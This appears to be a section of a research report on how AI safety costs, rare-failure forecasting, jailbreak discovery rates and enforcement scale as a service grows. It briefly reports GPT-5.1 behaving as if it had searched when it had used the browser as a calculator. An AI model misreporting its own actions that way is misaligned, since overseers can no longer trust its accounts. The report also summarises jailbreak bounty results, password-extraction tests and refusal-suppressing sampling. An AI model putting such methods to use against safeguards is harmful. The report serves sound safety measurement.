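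The exponent β varied widely between model families. Each doubling of model size cut the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in the Ministral-3 family, giving exponents of about 0.40 and 0.10. At those rates, a tenfold cut in error would need a model about 340 times as large in the Qwen3.5 family and more than three billion times as large in the Ministral-3 family. No developer would enlarge a model just to improve its probe, and the probe's error isn't a failure rate in deployment. Still, the comparison shows that a modest change in β can make an expensive target impossible to reach.

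More labeled examples helped only up to a point. For the model with about 7 billion parameters, Wu and Wei's fitted formula gives an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 examples, 0.10 with 100,000, and still about 0.10 with a million, because the error has almost reached the floor set by the model's size. Labeling is a one-time cost with γ = 0, but past 100,000 examples β is close to zero, so further spending on labels would barely reduce harm at any volume. This floor is less serious than a weakness shared by every layer, because developers can escape it by using a larger model or a different detector.

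A growing service usually moves to larger models, which may be harder or easier to protect. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort of meeting a fixed safety target changes with model size, and made some first measurements. For one family of text classifiers, the compute needed to get the attack success rate below 10% rose about fourfold for each tenfold increase in size (95% interval 2.6 to 6.0). The effort needed to meet a target for false answers from Qwen2.5 models hardly changed with size. Canale treats each exponent as specific to one combination of risk, method and test, and makes no claim about current frontier models.

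The formula is more useful for checking what a claim about affordability assumes than for forecasting a budget. A developer that promised to hold total harm level through tenfold growth while only doubling its spending would have to show that the doubling cuts the failure rate by 90%. That requires a β of at least 3.3, even if every use shares the same safeguards. The derivation also assumes that growth does not change the failure curve, but new users and attackers may shift it.

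### Is a constant total a reasonable aim?

Because the constant-total standard ignores benefits, a service at its volume limit would have to turn away a hundred million further exchanges even if they prevented far more harm than they caused. If harm may rise in proportion to benefit, the required spending is much lower. In the earlier example, where use grew twelvefold and benefit sixfold, the failure rate would have to halve, which takes twice the spending for a shared safeguard with β = 1. Keeping total harm constant would take 12 times the spending, and keeping the failure rate constant would take no increase. If benefit grows as N^b, spending must grow as N^(γ + (1 − b)/β), so the extra spending beyond what a constant rate requires disappears as b approaches 1.

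Many people would not accept this kind of trade for severe harms. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, puts a price on ordinary failures and weighs them against the system's usefulness, but it sets a budget for severe harm that the developer must stay within. Its argument is that adding a severity score to a sum of money would give a number with no meaningful unit.

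Applying the strict standard only to severe harms also costs less. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on shared safeguards with β = 1, including $1 million on severe harms. After tenfold growth, holding all harm at its original total would cost $100 million. Holding severe harm at its original total and ordinary harm at its original rate would cost $19 million, with $10 million for severe harm and $9 million for ordinary harm. The developer might spend more or less than $9 million on ordinary harm, depending on how much damage each further dollar prevented.

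*RADE*, however, measures the probability of each kind of failure per request. A fixed cap on that probability is a constant-rate standard, so it would allow ten times as many severe failures if the number of requests grew tenfold.

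## Does a safeguard's failure rate stay the same at larger volume?

The spending formulas in the previous section assume that a safeguard works equally well at any volume. This is true of the average failure rate as long as the model, the safeguards and the mix of uses stay the same, because the billionth exchange is then no more likely to go wrong than the first. In practice, the mix of uses seldom stays the same. Even when the average holds steady, the worst case so far gets worse as a service grows, because more volume brings stranger exchanges. The developer also knows less in advance, because a test of a given size covers a smaller share of what users will do.

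### Elicitation probabilities

Most safety tests ask a model each question once and record whether the answer was harmful. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. This gives information about how likely a harmful answer was, even when the test produced none.

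They use these probabilities to define several measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

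Here p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the individual queries. Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low, because many small chances add up.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

To forecast these risks from a small test, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, allows for a few different shapes at the upper end of a distribution. The researchers assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

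log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and ψ(n) its score. At that score S equals 1/n, so −log n = aψ(n) + b, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Since ψ = −log(−log p), the quantity −log p equals e^(−ψ). Substituting ψ(n) gives the forecast:

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law in n. Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, and Q(n) rises toward 1. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

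For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold rise in n.

| Queries (n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Chance of at least one harmful answer | Average failure rate |
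|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.3 per million |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.3 per million |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% | 1.3 per million |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 73% | 1.3 per million |
| 10 million | 16% | over 99.9% | 1.3 per million |

The average failure rate is the same in every row, but a small test would probably underestimate it. In this example, about nine-tenths of harmful answers come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 queries contains at most a few of those. A developer relying on such tests would see its measured failure rate rise as the service grew, even if the system had not changed.

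### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models were to reply to each query with a particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

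Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. This difference is important because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

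However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by more than three on average. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

The probability of one exact sentence is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the cases where some query in the larger set had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did.

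The forecasts also worked for unwanted behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

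### Asking the same question 10,000 times

All those models date from 2024. A more recent paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), measures how often models give harmful answers, whatever the wording. It tests five fairly small open-weight models on 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks.

| Model | Questions where the model's most likely answer was harmful | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
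|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when they answer each question once, but not when they answer it 10,000 times. This matters for a growing service because users repeat popular questions. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a question harmfully, it will do so on average about once in 27 years if users ask the question once a day, and about once a day if they ask it 10,000 times a day.

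As deployment grows, users also phrase the same questions in new ways. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question in 25 ways, without trying to get around any safeguard, and found that the probability of eliciting a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In a sample of 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts for 11% of the questions as originally worded. The figure was 61% when they used the rewording of each question that was most likely to elicit a harmful answer.

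Measuring such small probabilities by direct sampling takes a very large number of samples, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

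They also predicted the worst-case risk on questions they had held back, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test because the held-back set was little more than twice the size of the set they measured, and most questions probably had versions in both sets, since they split the rewordings at random.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Developers could avoid forecasting altogether by testing so many uses that even rare failures would appear. Suppose testers run n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

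3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, testers need 30 million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in ten million uses. If one trial fails, they need about 47 million in total. The system also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 43 million uses has only an even chance of completing 30 million trials without a failure.

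Under the constant-total standard, the testing burden grows with volume. If a service with N uses may have F failures, its rate must be below F/N, and showing this takes

n = 3N / F

clean trials. A service with one billion exchanges a month and an allowance of 100 failures needs 30 million trials. At ten billion exchanges, it needs 300 million. For a developer that has to demonstrate a constant total, testing is therefore no longer a fixed cost per model, but one that rises in proportion to volume.

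This much testing may still be affordable for ordinary harms. At an illustrative price of one cent per trial, 300 million trials cost $3 million. Direct testing is infeasible for catastrophes, because keeping the chance of even one below 1% requires a failure rate below 0.01/N, where N is the number of exchanges the service will handle. Demonstrating that rate takes 300N trials without a failure, or 300 times the service's total volume.

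Real use also supplies trials. A service with a billion exchanges a day handles 30 million in 43 minutes, or in three days if it first releases a new model to 1% of its users. A large service can therefore learn its failure rate much sooner than a small one, but only if its monitoring catches the failures, and those failures harm users or other people while the developer learns. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic, so that a developer could see the highest elicitation probabilities rising and act before a failure.

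The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 million trials consist of 300,000 situations, each in 100 nearly identical versions, they may count as only 300,000 trials, which would establish a rate of one in 100,000 rather than one in ten million. Since rewording can change elicitation probabilities so much, the effective number of trials is probably somewhere in between.

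### What forecasts can replace

Forecasting reduces the number of test queries by a factor of 100 or more, but it reduces the computing power needed by less. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, they needed 100 to 500 per query, so a test of 1,000 queries would take at least 100,000 answers. Importance sampling could reduce that number considerably.

A forecast is also an estimate, while the rule of three gives an upper limit at a stated confidence level. Because the average error in aggregate risk is a factor of 20, a cautious developer might aim for a system 20 times safer than its target. If each doubling of spending halves the failure rate, this margin would multiply the developer's safeguard budget by 20. The extra spending on safeguards could then far exceed what forecasting saves on tests.

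The method assumes that the line through the highest scores stays nearly straight up to deployment size, and that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be worst. Neither assumption is certain to hold in practice. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines both. It uses messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

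Chance probably doesn't explain this result. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random variation usually makes these forecasts too high, at least with the standard way of fitting the line. The original experiments are consistent with this, since only 34% of their forecasts were too low. The underestimates on the toxic messages probably came from the shape of the tail, from rare kinds of message missing from the test, or from both.

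In one of their experiments, a model had instructions to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attempts to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the results from ordinary prompts doesn't show how well the effective ones work, and a more sophisticated formula couldn't fix that if the two groups had little in common.

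Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the formula. They trained models so that the highest scores lay closer to a straight line, which cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password experiment and about threefold on the toxic messages. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters. The training requires scores for as many queries as a deployment would handle, so it saves effort mainly for developers that need many forecasts.

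Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in stages instead of by extrapolation. A tester might keep the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the worst one in 1,000 of the original distribution. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their weights. But they measured only overlong and repetitive replies, using artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary. The probabilities changed substantially depending on which vocabulary they used, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in deployment.

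### When the mix of uses changes

All these methods need test queries that resemble real use, which is harder to arrange when a service is growing. The overall failure rate is an average over kinds of use:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A service's overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of exchange, weighted by each kind's share of the total. Suppose a service handles one billion exchanges a month in languages its developer has tested well, with one failure per million. It then adds another billion a month in languages where its safeguards fail ten times per million. The average rises to 5.5 per million and monthly failures rise from 1,000 to 11,000, although existing users are no less safe. Growth can also lower the average, for instance if the first users were enthusiasts who liked to test the system's limits and later users mostly want help writing letters.

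A shift toward longer agent tasks can also steeply raise a service's failure rate per task, even if its failure rate per action stays constant. The small risk in each action adds up over the task, as it does with wrong refusals.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a real service. The OpenAI team took earlier ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the results. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI now uses the method before releases, alongside red-teaming and targeted tests.

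Models' rates of misbehavior were not stable. For the median category of misbehavior, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those periods, so the variation can't all come from users. The study doesn't show whether volume contributed to the variation.

Forecasts for common kinds of misbehavior were only somewhat less accurate when they used an outdated mix of conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. When they forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from conversations with GPT-5.2, most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. If the test software had matched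 the service perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

This is reassuring about gradual change in ordinary chat, but the ChatGPT data excluded business accounts, file attachments, the developer interface and the Codex coding tool, where much of the change in use may be happening. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show how well the method would work if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

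The study also provides little evidence about very rare failures, because it could detect new kinds of misbehavior only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. Misbehavior just below that rate could occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two mixes of use can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once a deployment is large enough. A developer could therefore see no change in its average and still face a much worse tail, even before anyone deliberately searches for the safeguard's weakest points.

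### Copies that fail together

Because copies of one model share their flaws, total harm is much less predictable than if failures were independent. Suppose a service handles one billion exchanges, with an average failure rate of one per million. If failures are independent, it will have about 1,000 failures, give or take 32. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 exchanges, and that otherwise it never fails. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but the service will have either none or about 100,000.

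In general, if the model's failure rate is uncertain, with mean p̄ and standard deviation σ, the variance of the number of failures is approximately

N p̄ + N² σ²

The first term comes from ordinary chance and the second from the flaws that all copies share. Only the first averages out as the service grows. At ten billion exchanges, independent failures would vary by only 1% around their mean of 10,000, but in the example the shared flaw keeps the standard deviation at about ten times the mean at any volume. A developer can therefore meet the constant-total standard on average and still have a month with 100 times the harm it allowed for. It would need spare review and repair capacity for that month, or would have to shut down part of the service.

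GPT-5.1 had a mild example of a shared flaw. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and found that their method would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, though, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. At those rates, a billion conversations would include 352,000 cases instead of the forecast 17,000.

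Testing works well against shared flaws that ordinary use triggers. A flaw that causes one failure in 10,000 exchanges has a 95% chance of appearing in 30,000 representative trials. Flaws are more dangerous when no test contains their trigger, such as a new tool, a particular date or an event in the news. A gradual release can also miss these flaws if the trigger occurs only after everyone has the model.

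Running several different models would limit the damage from any one flaw. If the service divided its traffic among ten models, each with its own independent 1% chance of a flaw, the expected number of failures would stay at 1,000. The chance of at least one flawed model would rise to almost 10%, but each flawed model would cause about 10,000 failures instead of 100,000. This is better for harms that a developer can repair if they come in manageable numbers, but worse for a catastrophe that needs only one failure, because at least one flawed model is nearly ten times as likely.

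## Does growth help attackers more than defenders?

Users mostly run into the rare failures described in the previous section by chance, but people who want to misuse a system search for its weakest points and share what they find. As a service grows, more people try to misuse it and each success is worth more, but the developer also has more money and evidence to work with.

### What each side gains

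Attackers have fixed costs too. Suppose a weakness takes 30 hours to find and an attacker's time is worth $100 an hour. The $3,000 search is worthwhile on a service where the weakness would earn $100,000, but not on one where it would earn $1,000. A larger service therefore attracts attackers who would have ignored a small one, and some of them will be more skilled. Once someone finds a weakness, it may work on every account until the developer fixes it, and others can use it without repeating the search.

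Defenders also save as a service grows, because one repair protects every use. The repair's crowding exponent is therefore close to 0. A $35,000 bounty, the most Anthropic offered for attacks on its classifiers, costs 3.5 cents per exchange on a service with a million exchanges and 0.0035 cents on one with a billion. A large operator can also employ full-time specialists in fraud or biological weapons.

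With more traffic, a developer also detects rare misuse sooner. Suppose a kind of misuse occurs once in ten million exchanges and the developer's monitoring recognizes 1% of cases. The developer would first notice it after about a day on a service with a billion exchanges a day, and after about 1,000 days on one with a million. But each service would have had about 100 harmful uses by then. More traffic shortens the wait, but only better monitoring reduces the harm done before the first detection. The larger service still has less harm per exchange, because the repair protects much more later traffic.

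### Adding attackers to the spending formula

The earlier spending formulas assumed that harmful attempts grow in step with use. Suppose instead that attempts, including copies of known attacks, grow as N^a, and that the share that succeeds is A / E^β. To keep harm per use constant,

S must grow as N^(γ + (a − 1)/β)

and to keep total harm constant,

S must grow as N^(γ + a/β)

When a = 1, these results match the earlier ones. In the first section's example, attempts at misuse tripled when the service doubled, so a is about 1.6. The table shows how much spending must grow when use grows tenfold, for a fully shared safeguard (γ = 0) with β = 1.

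| Attempts compared with use | a | Spending, constant rate | Spending, constant total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow more slowly | 0.8 | 0.6 times | 6.3 times |
| Grow in step | 1 | 1 times | 10 times |
| Grow faster | 1.6 | 4 times | 40 times |

If revenue grows in proportion to use, the developer can afford the safeguard as long as its cost grows no faster than use. Under the constant-rate standard, this shared safeguard stays affordable even if attempts grow almost as the square of use. Under the constant-total standard, it takes a rising share of revenue as soon as attempts grow faster than use. With a = 1.6, growth therefore favors the defender under the constant-rate standard and the attacker under the constant-total standard.

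Attackers can also change the other two exponents, β and γ. They target the weakest safeguards, so further spending on a strong classifier may stop few of them, which lowers β. If they overload the repair team, γ rises.

### How often paid testers found serious weaknesses

The best public figures on the discovery of weaknesses come from Anthropic's four systems for blocking help with CBRN weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate behind each count, assuming discoveries are independent.

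| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Per million attempts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, but all four ranges overlap. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the newer one about 15% of the time. One more discovery would have given the production system a higher rate than either of the two before it.

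The tests also differed, because for the last two systems Anthropic raised the top bounty, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably made each attempt more effective. If so, the rates understate how much the newer systems improved.

The hours are even harder to compare because they don't all measure the same kind of success. On the rebuilt 2025 design, testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, and they estimated that each took 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The figures for the other systems cover any serious weakness. The average was 33 hours for the cascade, and the single discovery on the production system took 30 hours.

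Cunningham and colleagues report total effort only for the production system, which testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking. They averaged 114 attempts an hour, or about one every half minute, so software probably sent many of them. As attackers automate more of the work, attempts could multiply without more human hours.

Discovery rates also depend on who is looking for attacks. Nobody in the bounty program found an attack on the cascade that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

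### How repair time determines the harm

If attempts on the production system grew a hundredfold, to 19.8 million, and the discovery rate stayed the same, we would expect 100 serious weaknesses instead of one. Given the uncertainty in the rate, the expected number could range from about 3 to 560. Some would be duplicates found by different people, and repairs might make the remaining weaknesses harder to find.

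The harm depends on how much people use each weakness before the developer fixes it. In an invented example, if people discover one weakness a month and use it 50 times a day, and the developer takes 30 days to fix it, each month's discovery leads to 1,500 harmful uses. The table shows what happens if both ordinary use and attempts grow a hundredfold.

| Situation | Harmful uses with 30-day repair | Repair time for a constant rate | Repair time for a constant total |
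|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 1,500 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 100 times the discoveries, same use of each | 150,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 100 times the discoveries, each used 100 times as often | 15 million | 7 hours | 4 minutes |

Repair time has two parts, because the developer must first notice the weakness. If monitoring recognizes a share d of harmful uses, people use a weakness u times a day, and a fix takes r days after the first detection, the average number of harmful uses per weakness is

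1/d + u × r

With d = 1%, u = 50 and r = 1 day, attackers use the weakness an average of 100 times before it is noticed and 50 more times before it is fixed, for a total of 150. If they use it 5,000 times a day, the total is 100 + 5,000 = 5,100. The first term stays the same because heavier use exposes the weakness sooner. The second grows with use, so a large service gains much more than a small one from shortening the time between noticing a weakness and fixing it.

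An attacker who keeps a discovery private can avoid both terms. Someone who uses a weakness only 20 times has an 82% chance of going unnoticed at this level of monitoring, however much other traffic the service handles.

When a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, the important measure is the share of time that at least one weakness is open. With one discovery a month and repairs that take three days, that share is about 10%. With 100 discoveries a month, ten weaknesses are open on average, and there is almost always at least one. Getting back to 10% would require repairing each weakness within 43 minutes. Some repairs involve retraining a classifier and checking that it doesn't block harmless requests, so the developer would probably also have to make weaknesses rarer.

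### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers evidence from outside the companies. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the one with stronger safeguards. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

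If discoveries depend only on the hours attackers put in, a fortyfold rise in the time per discovery offsets a fortyfold rise in attack hours. If attack hours grow in step with use, and use doubles every ten months as ChatGPT's did, attack hours would take almost four and a half years to grow that much. So over those six months, safeguards on those requests improved far more than would have been needed to offset the growth in attack hours.

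But the comparison covers only two models, and other developers may not have made the same progress. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) noted that protection varied between companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an institute researcher put the time at about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others'. The researcher said companies had strengthened their models against only some kinds of misuse. A fraudster may therefore face much weaker safeguards than someone asking about pathogens.

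The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the attacks in its early tests were basic. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when testers repeated the same attack five times.

Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of an attack's cost. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace expert hours with computing power, finding jailbreaks will get cheaper as computing does, unless developers use the same tools to find and fix the weaknesses first.

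### Has enforcement kept up with use?

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports how many accounts the company bans each half-year. The table combines its July 2026 figures with those from January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025. Anthropic doesn't publish its total use on the same basis, so revenue is a rough substitute. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the revenue figures and reports that most of the revenue comes from usage charges.

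| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Revenue | Bans per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | Under $386 million | Over 2,850 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | $1.16 billion | 595 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | $3.43 billion | 423 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | $16.29 billion | 700 |

($386 million is Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2024, so the ratio for that half-year is a minimum.)

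Whether bans have grown faster than revenue depends on the starting point. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans rose 16.5-fold and revenue 14-fold, which is nearly the same. Measured from late 2024, bans rose about tenfold and revenue more than 42-fold. In the latest half-year alone, bans rose 7.9-fold and revenue 4.7-fold.

Revenue is a weak proxy for the number of exchanges. Anthropic can ban free accounts, but they bring in no revenue, and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If free use grew more slowly than paid use, bans per exchange may have risen even when bans per dollar fell.

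The grounds for a ban have also changed. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than 50% owned by firms in unsupported regions such as China and Russia, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. The two older editions of the hub cover only enforcement of the usage policy, while the two newer ones also cover enforcement of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so some banned users may not have intended any harm.

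The cost of handling appeals did grow with enforcement. Appeals rose 7.7-fold in the latest half-year, almost exactly in line with bans. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the 398,000 appeals would occupy about 64 people full-time for six months. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, up from 1,700, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. This suggests the company was making more mistakes, though it may also have become more lenient.

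Finding violators takes time, and they keep using the service until they are found. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers likely included other AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers, so the figure does not measure dangerous use. It does show that a developer can lose money by enforcing its rules, which weakens the argument that a larger operator will necessarily enforce them better.

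The next count of bans may jump again for reasons unrelated to attacks. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports that Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September 2026 and that Russian account owners faced mass bans in October.

OpenAI's figures are also hard to relate to usage. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network can have any number of accounts, and investigators choose which networks to pursue. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report described cases that "aren't typical misuse", in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

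### What would measure attacks per use

Ban totals count accounts, but some accounts are far more active than others. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that Anthropic traced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to just over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, whose operators were trying to copy Claude's abilities. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account. Those accounts equal only 0.03% of the bans in the first half of the year, so a developer could stop most of an attack and barely change its ban total.

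Counts of detected attacks would be better, but they depend on both the number of attempts and the share detected, which are unknown. If detections and use both rise tenfold, the number of attempts per use may be unchanged, or it may have doubled while the share detected halved. Public data isn't enough to tell which has happened, because developers publish neither the share of attacks they detect nor a consistent measure of use.

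A developer could estimate attempts per use by grading a random sample of exchanges every quarter with the same method. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attempt, a sample of ten million would contain about 100, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. The developer could also plant test cases to measure what share of known kinds of attack the monitoring detects. The same outside testers could attack each release with the same budget to show whether attackers' success per attempt is changing. A log of when each weakness was discovered and repaired, and of the uses in between, would show how much harm the weakness caused.

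As with costs, separating the effect of size from that of progress over time would require comparing services, ideally several companies that host the same open-weight model at different scales with the same safeguards. Even this would miss attempts that look harmless to the grader. A steady undercount would not hide the trend, but a growing problem would look stable if attackers got better at disguising their attempts.

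## How much protection is worth buying if total harm may rise?

Under the constant-total standard, a growing service can spend far more to prevent a harm than the harm would have cost. Economists usually recommend minimizing the sum of safeguard spending and remaining harm instead. A developer following this rule increases spending until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm, and accepts the remaining harm even if the total is higher than before the service grew.

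*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the rule to an invented manufacturer. One of its databases has a 60% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, so the expected loss is $60 million. The first $1 million of security spending cuts that to $15 million. The second million saves another $8.3 million, the third $2.9 million and the fourth $1.35 million. A fifth would save only about $730,000, so the company stops at $4 million, leaving an expected loss of $2.4 million.

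### How spending and harm grow together

With the power law from the earlier spending formulas, total harm is

H = A × h × N^(1 + γβ) / S^β

where S is spending, β is how steeply failures fall as spending rises, and γ is how far uses have to share the protection. One more dollar of spending prevents β × H / S dollars of harm. The sum of spending and harm is lowest when this equals one, which gives

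S = β × H

If β = 1, a developer's spending on safeguards should equal the harm that remains. A developer that spends $10 million a year while its failures cause $50 million of harm is spending too little, because another dollar would prevent about five dollars of harm.

Putting the formula for H into this condition gives S^(1 + β) = β × A × h × N^(1 + γβ). Spending and remaining harm therefore both grow as

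N^((1 + γβ) / (1 + β))

The table shows how many times larger each becomes after tenfold growth.

| Crowding exponent | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (one budget protects all uses) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| γ = 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| γ = 1 (each use needs its own spending) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For a fully shared safeguard, both grow more slowly than use, so harm per use falls even though total harm rises. For a safeguard that every use needs separately, both grow in proportion to use, whatever the value of β, so the rule gives the same answer as the constant-rate standard.

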